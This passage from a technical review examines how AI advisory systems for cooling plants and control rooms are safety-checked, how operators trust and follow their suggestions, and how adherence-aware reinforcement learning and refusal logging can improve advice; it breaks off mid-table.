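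They calibrated the twin against historical measurements and report average errors of 0.5% to 2.9% for six quantities, including power use and the temperature of the air returning from the room. The limits apply to the temperature and humidity of the air entering the servers, and neither is among the six. They also used the same twin to train, select and evaluate the policies. If the twin underestimates how hot the servers get with slow fans, a policy can learn to run the fans too slowly and still pass the evaluation, which has the same error.

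Their theoretical argument is that a policy's performance in the twin approaches its performance in the plant as the twin improves. One term in the bound on the difference is

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, and $\alpha$ is the largest error in the twin's probabilities for the next state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of only 1%, the term is 198 $R_{\max}$. The total discounted reward can only lie between −100 and 100 $R_{\max}$, so the bound says almost nothing unless the twin is nearly perfect. It also concerns total reward, which is no guarantee that a particular temperature stays below its limit.

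*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts two ways to check an action beforehand, simulation and symbolic checks. Symbolic checks test, for example, whether the named equipment exists and whether the plant can reach the intended state. They are simpler than simulation but do not predict the action's effects. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), software simulates each proposed action. If the action fails, the software sends the specific problem back to the language model so that it can revise its proposal.

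Vyas and Mercangöz compared several kinds of check in 20 fault scenarios. If nobody intervened, the plant stopped in 18 of them. When OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes and the only check was whether the control system could accept the command, the plant stopped in 9 scenarios. It stopped in 11 when a second call to the same model reviewed each action, and in 5 with either a 30-minute simulation or a set of rules about evidence, authority and operating procedures. With a different procedure, in which the model acted less often, the plant stopped in 7 scenarios without a check, 7 with simulation and 5 with the rules. They ran each combination once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

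Another version of the rules adds a simulation and compares the action with doing nothing. It measures the remaining safety margin for an upper limit $L$ as

$$m = \frac{L - s}{L - s_{\text{nom}}}$$

where $s$ is the predicted value and $s_{\text{nom}}$ the normal one. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the normal temperature is 43°F. If the water would peak at 44.0°F with no action and 44.5°F with the suggested one, the margin falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The software rejects any action that lowers the smallest margin in the plant by more than 0.2, so it rejects this one even though the water would stay below 45°F. This could help an advisory system, because leaving the settings alone is always one of the operator's options.

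The simulation tests used ideal conditions. The twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, and the plant's clock stopped while the software made its decision. Decisions that used the twin took about two to seven minutes on average. On a real plant, a suggestion could be several minutes old by the time the operator saw it. That delay might be acceptable for hourly advice, but not for a five-minute cycle.

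Engineers have used BCOOLER's filter and Google's eight mechanisms on real cooling plants, in both cases with the system controlling the equipment directly. Evidence for the action testing in DCVerse and *OperAItor* comes only from simulation, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* observes more generally that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms. To close this gap, *LC-Opt* (2025), which trains cooling policies in a simulation of Frontier, proposes running them first on a small physical test rig, then in shadow mode at a real data centre, and finally with supervised control of non-critical equipment.

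## When do operators trust and follow the advice?

A suggestion that passes every safety check still has no effect if the operator doesn't follow it. Trust is roughly the operator's belief that the advice is usually good, while reliance is acting on it. An operator can have one without the other. Google's operators found the recommendations useful but too much work to carry out, and an operator in a hurry may follow advice they distrust because they have no time to work out an alternative.

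Operators overrely on advice when they follow bad suggestions that a reasonable check would have caught, and underuse it when they refuse or ignore good ones. A plant can measure adherence, the probability that an operator carries out a suggestion, from its log, but adherence does not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Suppose 90 of 100 suggestions are good and save $5 each, while the other 10 are bad and cost $200 each.

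| Operator | Good suggestions followed | Bad suggestions followed | Adherence | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 100% | −$1,550 |
| Checks well | 80 | 1 | 81% | +$200 |
| Checks badly | 73 | 8 | 81% | −$1,235 |

The operators who check the advice well follow it as often as those who check it badly, and the operator who always follows it loses the most money. To tell good checkers from bad ones, someone has to judge every suggestion, including the refused ones, whose effects nobody can observe because they were never carried out.

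### Faster reactions in a simulated plant

A simulator makes this easier because the researchers know what is wrong with the plant. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested advice in a simulated control room for a plant that turns methanol into formaldehyde. Their 48 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. All of them had written procedures on a screen, and 25 also had a box that suggested what to do. Each volunteer faced three faults:

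1. The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
3. A cooling fault that nobody can fix from the control room threatens to overheat the reactor. The operator has to control its temperature while many alarms sound.

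The advice came mostly from an influence diagram, a model that combines the probability of each outcome with how bad it would be. For the tank faults, the researchers built it from the plant's physical equations, and it forecasts the next ten minutes. After the first fault, for example, it recommends a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour. A reinforcement learning agent then suggests an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range. The experiment therefore tested the combined system, in which reinforcement learning supplied one number. The researchers also designed the models around these faults, but a real plant will have faults that nobody modelled.

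Volunteers with advice reacted much sooner to the first two tank faults. On average, they switched the nitrogen control to manual 107 seconds after the first fault began, compared with 276 seconds without advice. For the second fault, the averages were 63 and 267 seconds. Reaction times to the third fault did not differ significantly. Part of the gain probably came from the warning itself, because the suggestion box could announce a fault before the first alarm. The experiment had no group that received an early warning without advice.

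Faster reactions did not clearly prevent failures. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 people from each group and found no significant difference in error rate for any fault. With groups this small, the study could have detected only a large difference in failures. Advice did make the consequences less serious in the second scenario. It also improved "overall performance" for both tank faults, but that grade depends on how quickly people recovered, so it is mostly another measure of speed.

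During the alarm flood of the third scenario, people with advice acknowledged more alarms, which was the only significant difference. They did slightly worse at keeping the reactor from overheating, lasting an average of 680 seconds instead of 788, though this difference was not significant. Amazu and colleagues call this measure "response time", but in this scenario they define it as survival time, so a shorter time is worse.

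The full experiment had 92 participants in four groups and also tested simpler kinds of help. Prioritising the alarms lowered the error rate during the alarm flood, but adding the advice did not. This result needs some caution because the researchers ran about 30 tests on each pair of groups and would expect one or two to look significant by chance. The participants with prioritised alarms also set the cooling temperature less accurately. Even so, a plant whose operators face floods of alarms should probably prioritise them before it adds advice to the screen.

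### Less effort, or less attention?

The evidence that advice reduced mental workload is weaker than the abstract of the 2024 paper suggests. Volunteers rated their workload on a standard questionnaire with six scales. Only frustration was lower with advice, and the overall score did not differ between the groups. If advice had no effect and the seven comparisons (the six scales and the overall score) were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one significant result.

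In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 41 participants, adjusting for each person's readings before the first alarm. Pupils were 5% to 9% smaller when participants had advice, which the researchers interpret as lower mental load. Heart rate, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. But smaller pupils might also mean that participants were thinking less about the plant, which would be worrying.

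Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, in two ways. Participants rated their own awareness after each scenario, and these ratings did not differ between those with advice and those without. When observers questioned them during the scenarios, those with advice scored significantly lower on monitoring the plant and on explaining their intervention. If both results are right, people with advice understood less without noticing. The researchers suggest overreliance as a possible cause.

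However, the groups took slightly different tests. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) lists the questions, and those for people with advice include some about the advice itself. Observers also asked these people their first question as early as the second minute, while many others got theirs around the sixth. People questioned that early had seen less of the fault develop, so the lower scores may partly reflect the timing. Asking both groups the same questions at the same stage of the fault would make the comparison fairer.

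### Who followed the suggestions

Many participants preferred the written procedures, although the advice was available throughout. Some turned to the advice only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure. Others tried to follow both at once, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and gave up on the advice. Often the two didn't actually conflict, because the advice was a shortened version of the procedure, adapted to the current state of the plant. An operator who doesn't know this may mistake a missing step for an error.

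Some underuse of the advice was unrelated to trust. Several participants did not notice a suggestion at first, and others accidentally skipped steps. Participants were also supposed to press a button to acknowledge each suggestion before following it, but they frequently forgot. A log of button presses would therefore have left out some suggestions that participants followed and included any they acknowledged but did not follow.

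A better measure is how closely operators' settings match the suggested values. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for a reinforcement learning agent's suggestions. Participants who stayed closer to the suggested values tended to recover faster and answer the observers' questions better. Following the advice may have helped them, or they may have already understood the fault and so had more time to match the suggested value. The researchers treat the agent's value as ideal, so the measure counts every departure from it as an error, even when the participant had a good reason.

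People who said they trusted the advice had also reacted faster. The researchers asked about trust only after all three scenarios, when participants already knew the outcomes, so trust may have made them faster, or a quick recovery may have led them to trust the advice. The paper contradicts itself about whether people with or without advice performed better overall, so it is a poor guide to the difference between the two groups.

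Alarms can also stop people from following advice they have asked for. In the third scenario, participants were supposed to call a supervisor, who told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm and leave the others. None of them concentrated only on that alarm. People who can't follow a simple instruction from a supervisor during an alarm flood are unlikely to follow more detailed suggestions on a screen.

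From these observations, Amazu and colleagues conclude that operators should rely on their own judgement first and choose when to see the advice. This might protect their understanding, but they would lose the early warning that probably produced much of the measured benefit. The approach suits advice about energy use better than advice about faults. If an operator spends five minutes deciding on a water temperature before looking at a suggestion that would have saved 30 kW, the delay wastes 2.5 kWh. In an emergency, a five-minute delay could determine whether the plant shuts down.

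### Pricing attention on the power grid

Electricity grid operators have a similar problem on a larger scale. Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French grid company RTE argue in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that operators face more information, uncertainty and software than existing control-room displays can help them handle. One response is an assistant that manages the grid on its own and calls in an operator when it predicts that it will fail.

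This assistant has to be sparing with its calls. *Learning to Run a Power Network* is a series of competitions in which software agents operate a simulated grid. For a version about trust, *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) gives each agent an attention budget $\alpha$, which changes at every five-minute step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent raises an alarm} \\ \min\left(3,\; \alpha_t + \dfrac{1.5}{288}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

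Each alarm uses 1 unit of the budget, which recovers by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. The agent therefore needs about 16 hours to recover one alarm, and if it raises three in a row, it has none left for the next problem. Alarms in the last 10 minutes before a blackout earn no credit, because a person would have no time to study the situation. The agent scores well by recognising early that it is heading for trouble and indicating which area of the grid is affected.

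An industrial advisory system could use the same calculation. Hourly suggestions would require the operator's attention 24 times a day, 16 times as often as this budget allows. Checking one water temperature takes far less effort than studying a threatened blackout, so each suggestion could reasonably count for less against the budget. If each counted as 1/16 of a request for attention, the budget would just cover hourly advice. The system could then save its suggestions for the hours when they are most useful.

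The competition weighs demands on the operator's attention the same at all times, although a real operator has much more attention to spare on a quiet night than during an alarm flood. Abbas and colleagues propose estimating the operator's state from records of the process, the alarms and the operator's actions. They report that their statistical model predicted failure with 95.8% accuracy in the third scenario of the formaldehyde experiment. They did not use the predictions to change the help that people received, so it is unclear whether better timing would have prevented any failures.

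Other grid assistants propose actions instead of raising alarms. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adapts an agent trained to control a grid alone so that it recommends actions to an operator. The screen shows the likely effect of each option, and the software carries out the one the operator confirms. The software computes recommendations in under three seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how long an operator needs to compare the options or whether they would spot a bad one.

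According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), AI decision support in grid control rooms is "still in its infancy", and a tool called GridOptions is among the first in use. It gives operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. Having to choose a plan makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, though operators could still get used to picking the first on the list. The paper recommends introducing such tools gradually so that operators can learn how the tools behave and come to trust them.

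### Who gains and who gets the blame

An operator can trust the advice and still have good reasons to ignore it. Suppose a suggestion would save 30 kWh over the next hour, worth $3, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an outage that costs $100,000. The expected loss is $1, so the firm gains $2 on average and should want the operator to accept the suggestion.

The operator's own calculation is different. If they consider only their own interests, they will follow the suggestion when

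$$b\,s > p\,B + c$$

where $s$ is the saving, $b$ is the operator's share of it, $p$ is the probability of an outage, $B$ is what the blame would cost them and $c$ is the effort of making the change. In most plants $b$ is close to zero. Even a tiny risk of blame, or the effort alone, is then enough for a refusal. An outage at the usual settings is also easier to explain afterwards than one that followed an unusual change. The grid assistant from 2023 deliberately leaves the final decision with a person to preserve accountability, so the person who confirms an action also answers for it.

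The trials at the Chinese power stations showed that operators do follow energy advice, so they must have other motives. They may have instructions to follow it, want the plant to run well, or be curious about what the software has found. But they will follow a given piece of advice only if these motives outweigh the risk, which grows when the advice looks strange.

The formaldehyde experiment is weak evidence about this trade-off. Its participants had no job at stake, and their plant was already failing, so doing nothing was dangerous. In a real emergency, following the recommended steps may also protect an operator from blame. Operators usually get energy advice when the plant is running normally and leaving the settings alone is safe. They could therefore follow it much less often than they would follow advice in a simulated emergency, even if it were equally good.

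A firm could promise not to blame operators who follow suggestions within approved limits. Operators would then have less reason to refuse good advice, but also less reason to check for bad advice. Paying a bonus for each accepted suggestion would be worse, because the operator in the table who accepts everything and loses $1,550 would earn the largest bonus. The firm would do better to judge each acceptance or refusal by whether it was reasonable given what the operator could see at the time.

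### Losing practice

Operators need practice to recognise bad advice. Amazu, Abbas and colleagues (2023) note in *Decision Making for Process Control Management in Control Rooms* that automation leaves operators less involved in manual control. When the automation fails, an operator who has mostly been watching has to take over at the most difficult moment.

An advisory system avoids part of this problem because people still enter the settings themselves, but they may lose practice in choosing them. An operator who has copied a condenser-water temperature from a screen for a year may no longer have a good idea of what it should be. The lower awareness scores in the formaldehyde experiment are consistent with this, but the session lasted two hours, including training, and the students had little control-room skill to lose.

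Plants could check whether operators are losing practice by giving them some shifts without suggestions, or by asking them to write down their own setting before they see the software's, and then tracking whether their choices get worse over the months. Comparing the written settings with the final ones would also show how often operators change a good setting to a bad one after seeing the advice, which is direct evidence of overreliance.

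### Does letting people adjust the advice help?

Designers often expect people to use advice more if they can adjust it. The experiments with the formaldehyde plant do not test this, because every participant who received advice could enter a different value. Testing it would require a second group that could only accept or reject each suggestion. Offering several plans, as GridOptions does, also gives operators some control, but choosing between finished plans is different from adjusting one.

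Higher use would not necessarily mean larger savings. In the earlier example, the system suggested lowering the condenser water from 74°F to 70°F. If operators can only accept or refuse, and half of them accept, the average change is 2°F. If they can adjust the value, perhaps 80% will use the advice but go only half as far, to 72°F. The average change is then 1.6°F. If savings are proportional to the change in temperature, the plant saves a fifth less even though use has risen from 50% to 80%. Letting operators adjust the value would be worthwhile if they mostly held back on the suggestions that were wrong.

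## How should the advice change if only some of it is followed?

Software that plans several steps ahead usually assumes that the operator will carry out every step. An operator who follows the first suggestion and refuses the second can leave the plant worse off than if the software had given no advice.

Suppose a cooling plant costs $100 to run for an evening under the operator's usual practice, and the software can start with one of two suggestions. The ambitious one is to switch off a chiller now and lower the condenser-water temperature an hour later, so the remaining chiller can carry the load cheaply. If the operator does both, the evening costs $80. If the operator does only the first, the remaining chiller works harder than it should and the evening costs $120. The modest suggestion is a small setpoint change that brings the cost to $90 whatever happens later.

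Let $\theta$ be the operator's adherence. Once the operator has switched off the chiller, the expected cost of the ambitious plan is

$$80\,\theta + 120\,(1-\theta) = 120 - 40\,\theta$$

This is below $90 only if $\theta$ exceeds 0.75, and below $100 only if it exceeds 0.5. The table includes the possibility that the operator refuses the first suggestion. The evening then costs $100 under either plan, so the thresholds stay the same.

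| Adherence | Expected cost, ambitious advice | Expected cost, modest advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $102.50 | $97.50 |
| 0.50 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 0.75 | $92.50 | $92.50 |
| 0.90 | $85.60 | $91.00 |
| 1.00 | $80.00 | $90.00 |

Software that assumes operators follow all of its advice compares $80 with $90 and always gives the ambitious advice. An operator who follows a quarter of that advice does worse than one who ignores all of it.

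### When refusals matter

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, turn this problem into a general model. If $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the suggested policy and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the operator's usual one, the plant runs under the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

At each step the operator follows the suggestion with probability $\theta$ and otherwise does what they would normally do. The best advice then comes from a small change to the standard calculation in reinforcement learning:

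$$V(s) = \max_{a}\big[\theta\,Q(s,a) + (1-\theta)\,Q(s,b(s))\big], \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected long-run reward from state $s$, $b(s)$ is the operator's usual action there and $s'$ is the next state. The reward $r$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ are as before. The second term in the square brackets does not depend on the suggestion $a$, so the software still suggests the action with the highest $Q$. Adherence changes the advice only through $V(s')$, which now accounts for the chance that the operator will refuse later suggestions. In the two-step example, adherence changes only the first suggestion.

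Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that in this model, for any adherence level $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1, advice designed for full adherence can do arbitrarily worse than usual practice. Advice designed for the true $\theta$ never does worse than usual practice, and its results never get worse as $\theta$ rises.

The best advice changes in jumps as adherence varies. The advice that is best under full adherence always remains best down to some adherence level below 1, which is 0.75 in the example. Usual practice is not always the best recommendation at very low adherence, although Grand-Clément and Pauphilet say it is. The modest advice in the example saves $10 whenever the operator follows it, so it beats usual practice at any adherence above zero.

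Engineers do not need to know $\theta$ exactly. If they know only that it lies in some range, planning for the lowest value gives the best worst case. For a range of 0.6 to 0.9, that means planning for 0.6 and giving the modest advice. If adherence turns out to be 0.9, this caution costs $5.40.

Refusals do not change the advice when an action affects only the immediate reward and not the state that follows. A change in water flow comes close to this if it takes effect within minutes and the operator can reverse it at the next step, but switching off a chiller that cannot restart for two hours limits what the operator can do later. The software can also ignore refusals in any state where usual practice already gets the best possible result, because it can recommend usual practice there.

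The harm from refusals also depends on what the operator does instead. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated a machine that wears out in stages, with a person who can repair it or wait. If the person's habit was always to wait, unadjusted advice lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return, but lost nothing at adherence of 0.88 or more. If the person's habit was to wait until the machine broke and then repair it, the loss was at most 4.01%, and about 0.5% once adherence reached 0.35.

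These results come from simulations, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also describe a field experiment that tested a similar idea. An algorithm at Alibaba's warehouses recommended box sizes to packers. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendation for orders where they expected packers to overrule it more than half the time. Refusals fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

### Learning how often an operator follows advice

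A new advisory system does not know $\theta$. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, estimate it while learning how the plant responds. Their software counts the share of suggestions that the person has carried out so far. After each action $u$ in state $x$, it moves its estimate $Q(x,u)$ towards the target

$$r(x,u) + \gamma\,\big[\theta\,\max_{a} Q(x',a) + (1-\theta)\,Q(x',b(x'))\big]$$

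where $x'$ is the next state. Ordinary Q-learning uses the same target with $\theta$ set to 1. In the two-step example with $\theta = 0.7$ and no discounting, ordinary Q-learning would learn that switching off the chiller leads to a cost of $80. The adherence-aware version would learn $92, which is more than $90, so it would give the modest advice.

Faros and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best advice if $\theta$ is constant, the software already knows the person's usual policy, and that policy always gives the same action in the same state. They tested it in simulations of shop inventory and machine replacement, not with people. At an adherence of 0.7, it earned more than ordinary Q-learning or usual practice. Below about 0.5, it did only slightly better than usual practice.

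The count can overstate adherence when it includes suggestions that match what the operator would have done anyway, since, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out, these give no evidence of adherence. Suppose 60 of 100 suggestions match usual practice, and the operator follows 20 of the other 40. Counting all 100 gives an adherence of 80%, but the operator followed only 50% of the suggestions that differed from usual practice. In the example, software using the 80% figure would choose the ambitious advice and save nothing on average, while the modest advice would have saved $5.

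### When to stay silent

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, add the option of giving no advice, in which case the person acts as usual. Adherence in their model can differ by state and by suggestion. To discourage unnecessary advice, they subtract a penalty from the reward each time the software speaks:

$$r_\beta = r - \beta \quad \text{if the software advises,} \qquad r_\beta = r \quad \text{if it stays silent}$$

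For a single decision with no later effects, advice is worth giving only if adherence times the saving exceeds $\beta$. If each suggestion takes $4 worth of the operator's attention, the modest advice, which saves $10, is worth giving only when adherence is above 0.4. Engineers who cannot easily put a dollar value on attention can set a limit instead, such as five suggestions per shift, and the software calculates when to use them. The grid competition's alarm budget is a similar limit, but it refills over time.

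Chen and colleagues offer two ways for the software to learn what to advise. If it already has a model of how the plant and the person behave, and lacks only the adherence levels, it starts by assuming full adherence and lowers its estimates as the person refuses advice. If it has none of this information, it first explores widely and then calculates good advice for every value of $\beta$ from the same data. This method would be hard to use in a plant because it explores without regard to reward.

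The tests used two simulated games with scripted players. In one, a bird crosses a grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. The scripted player followed most suggestions 90% of the time, but followed the suggestion to climb steeply only 70% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the software mostly gave no advice where the player already did well, which was the stretch with few walls for a star-chasing player and the stretch among the walls for a cautious one.

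Part of the benefit of withholding advice comes from Chen and colleagues' assumption that a person who refuses a suggestion always does something else. Suppose an operator chooses the right setting 95% of the time without help, and follows a suggestion to use it 90% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' model, advice lowers the chance of the right setting from 95% to 90%. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, an operator who disregards the suggestion may still choose that setting out of habit, so advice raises the chance to 99.5%. Which model is more accurate depends on whether operators ignore advice or react against it.

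Some evidence comes from people outside industry. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a learned policy for when to show supporting information to participants classifying images and emails. The policy helped more when participants followed the advice, so they still needed to follow it even when the information was well timed.

### Refusals that are not random

The mixture model treats refusals as random or, at worst, adversarial. But an operator may refuse because they know something the sensors don't show. Suppose a suggestion saves $10 on 80% of days but costs $20 on the other 20%, when a fan has a fault that no sensor detects. The operator knows when the fan is faulty and refuses on exactly those days. Adherence is 80%, and the suggestion saves an average of $8 a day. If the operator refused at random 20% of the time, it would save an average of only $3.20 a day.

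Records of the informed operator's decisions will mislead the software. Every suggestion the operator followed saved $10, so each refusal looks like a missed saving of $10. If managers respond by requiring operators to follow every suggestion, the average saving falls from $8 to $4. The theorem that higher adherence never worsens results does not apply here, because it assumes the software's model includes everything relevant.

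Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos (2024), in *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, use a richer model in which the person's hidden state, such as confidence or willingness to take advice, changes over time and affects what they do. But they assume that the person never has more information than the software, and argue that this holds in most applications because software can take in so much data. This is a poor assumption for an industrial plant, where an operator may hear a fault, such as a rattling fan, that the software's sensors don't detect.

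An operator's choice can instead be used as information about conditions the system cannot measure. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) describes policies that take the person's own choice as an input. In its toy example, the reward depends on a visible factor and a hidden one. The best policy using only the visible factor earns 0.4 on average, while one that could infer the hidden factor perfectly from the person's choice would earn 1.0. The gain depends on how much the choice reveals, and people do not always use their private knowledge well. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithm-assisted college advising, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when their insight was less valuable.

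What people do after refusing a suggestion may also depend on what was suggested. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces $\theta$ with the probability of every possible response to each suggestion. In its simulated car, accelerating gently has the lowest loss, 0.82. But the simulated drivers follow advice only 45% of the time, and most who reject this suggestion brake hard. Most who reject a suggestion to hold speed, the second-best action, accelerate. The expected loss is about 1.02 for suggesting gentle acceleration and 0.92 for suggesting holding speed, so the software should suggest holding speed. The mixture model would still suggest accelerating gently, because when there is only one decision, its best suggestion doesn't depend on how often people refuse.

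Adherence also changes with experience, and an estimate based on a simple count adjusts slowly. If an operator followed 900 of the first 1,000 suggestions but only 50 of the next 100, perhaps after a costly evening with one chiller, the estimate is still 86%. In the two-step example, the software would keep giving this operator the ambitious advice even though it no longer saves anything. Two models from health care allow for such changes. In *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026), the probability that a worker follows a suggestion equals their current trust, and the software chooses how serious a health problem must be before it makes a suggestion. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), following one recommendation affects the patient's engagement, which affects the chance that they follow the next.

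### What to record about refusals

Software cannot correct for any of this unless the plant's records contain more than sensor readings. They need four things for each suggestion:

- **The suggested action.** Without it, nobody can calculate adherence or tell which suggestions operators tend to refuse.
- **The executed action.** If a suggestion saves 10 kW and operators carry it out half the time, software that assumes they always do will learn that it saves 5 kW.
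- **The delay.** Suppose an operator enters an hourly suggestion after 40 minutes and it then saves 30 kW. It saves 10 kWh in that hour instead of 30. Software that doesn't know about the delay will credit the setting with a third of its true effect.
- **The reason for refusal.** A faulty fan calls for a new sensor or a temporary limit. A busy operator calls for fewer suggestions, and one who thinks the advice is wrong may need an explanation or may have found an error.

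Operators won't write a detailed explanation every time they refuse a suggestion, so it is more realistic to let them choose from a short list of reasons on the screen, including one for suggestions they did not see in time.

It would also help to know what the operator would have done without advice, because the mixture model uses this usual policy as well as adherence. Records from before the advice began can supply it at first, but they become outdated as habits change. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) notes that once an algorithm makes the decisions, people have little incentive to state their own preferred choice, or even to think about it. Operators who receive advice still make the decisions, but once they have seen a suggestion, their stated preference is no longer independent of it. The shifts without suggestions that would show whether operators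 are out of practice could also show what they would do without advice.

A detailed log of refusals also records what individual employees did. Ma and colleagues protect the people in their data by adding random noise to each recorded action before the learning software receives it. Their simulation had 3.2 million records for each of five suggestions. A single plant with hourly advice would produce only 8,760 records a year, which makes each one harder to hide. Restricting who can read the log is probably more practical. If operators expect managers to judge them by it, they will choose the reason that looks best, and the software will learn from that reason instead of the real one.

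## How can a suggestion that looks wrong to an operator be explained?

An operator who refuses a suggestion because it looks wrong may have spotted an error, or may be relying on a rule of thumb that doesn't fit the current conditions. Gamble and Gao say that spreading the cooling load over more equipment and making colder water in winter were new to Google's operators. Both practices went against rules of thumb, as did BCOOLER's colder condenser water. All three seem wasteful at first because running more machines or making colder water usually takes more energy, so the explanation has to show where the larger saving comes from.

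### More fans, but not more pumps

A cooling-tower fan's airflow is proportional to its speed, and the pressure it works against is roughly proportional to the square of its speed. Power depends on airflow times pressure, so it varies with the cube of the speed, and a fan at half speed needs about an eighth of its full power. Two fans in separate cells of a tower, each at half speed, move as much air as one at full speed but use about a quarter of the power. Real fans use slightly more power than this. A design manual on ManualsOnline gives half-speed power as about 15% of full power, which would make the total for two fans about 30%.

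Morrison (2014), an engineer at a cooling-tower manufacturer, gives the example of a tower with four cells. Running all four fans at about 56% speed cools the water as well as running two at full speed, with over 60% less fan energy. The four fans probably need more than half speed because, when only two run, the cells with idle fans still cool some water through natural draught. The American energy standard for buildings has required running fans this way since its 2013 edition. Gamble and Gao don't say which equipment their operators had in mind, but if it was tower fans, the software had found a practice that engineers already recommended.

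The argument fails for pumps that share a pipe. Each tower cell has its own path for the air, so halving the airflow through a cell cuts the pressure to a quarter. In a shared pipe, the pressure depends on the total flow. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2023) gives the relationship as

$$H = H_{\text{static}} + k\,Q^{1.9}$$

where $H$ is the pressure the pumps must supply, $H_{\text{static}}$ is the part needed to lift the water, $Q$ is the total flow and $k$ represents the resistance of the pipes. If two pumps each supply half the flow, $Q$ stays the same and so does $H$. Each pump then does half the work, and together they do as much as one pump did alone. They save energy only if they happen to be more efficient at the lower flow.

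Starting a second pump without slowing the first can increase power use more than flow. In an example from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Optimize Parallel Pumping Systems* (2006), one pump delivers 2,000 gallons per minute and draws 61.4 kW. Adding an identical pump raises the flow by 25%, to 2,500 gallons per minute, but raises power by 62%, to 99.6 kW.

Whether a suggestion to run a second chiller makes sense depends on the load. In BCOOLER's plant data, two chillers used more power than one at 200 tons and less at 800. Two probably used more at 200 tons because every running chiller has some losses regardless of its load, and these matter most when the load is small. At 800 tons, two chillers have twice the heat-exchanger surface, so each compressor has a smaller temperature difference to overcome. Luo and colleagues plotted only the chillers' own power. If a second chiller also needs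 extra pumps, the load at which it starts to save power will be higher for the plant as a whole.

### When colder water saves energy

In *Take it to the Limit, Or Just Halfway*, Schwedler (1998) used manufacturers' selection software to calculate how the trade-off between fan power and chiller power changes with load for a 1,000-ton chiller and a two-fan cooling tower.

| Chiller load | Fan speed | Water entering condenser (°F) | Chiller power (kW) | Fan power (kW) | Total (kW) |
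|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Full | 78.0 | 455 | 64 | 519 |
| 90% | Half | 87.0 | 530 | 9 | 539 |
| 80% | Full | 76.0 | 389 | 64 | 453 |
| 80% | Half | 84.5 | 444 | 9 | 453 |
| 50% | Full | 70.0 | 230 | 64 | 294 |
| 50% | Half | 76.0 | 252 | 9 | 261 |

Running the fans at full speed adds 55 kW of fan power at any load. At 90% load it saves 75 kW at the chiller, so the total falls by 20 kW. At 50% load it saves only 22 kW, so the total rises by 33 kW. An operator who has seen colder water save energy on a busy afternoon could be puzzled when the software suggests warmer water that evening. An explanation of either suggestion needs to include the load and the fan power, because colder water helps the chiller in both cases.

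The winter example involves the chilled water that goes to the building. Making this water colder normally takes more compressor power, so operators have reason to keep it as warm as they can. With free cooling the compressor is off, and making the water colder may take very little energy. Gamble and Gao don't say which machines then used less energy.

Lower pump power is one possible explanation. Suppose water leaves a plant at 45°F, returns at 57°F and carries away 800 tons of heat, which takes 1,600 gallons per minute. If the water leaves at 41°F and still returns at 57°F, it only takes 1,200 gallons per minute. A closed loop has no net lift, so $H_{\text{static}}$ is zero and pump power is proportional to $Q \times Q^{1.9}$, or $Q^{2.9}$. The 25% reduction in flow would cut pump power by about 57%, if the pumps stay equally efficient.

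### Explaining one suggestion in four ways

Software can't usually produce a physical account like these by itself, but several methods give partial explanations. Consider again the suggestion to lower the condenser water from 74°F to 70°F. Suppose it depends on only two readings, the cooling load and the wet-bulb temperature, and that the software would suggest these invented values:

| Load | Wet-bulb temperature 66°F | Wet-bulb temperature 60°F |
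|---|---|---|
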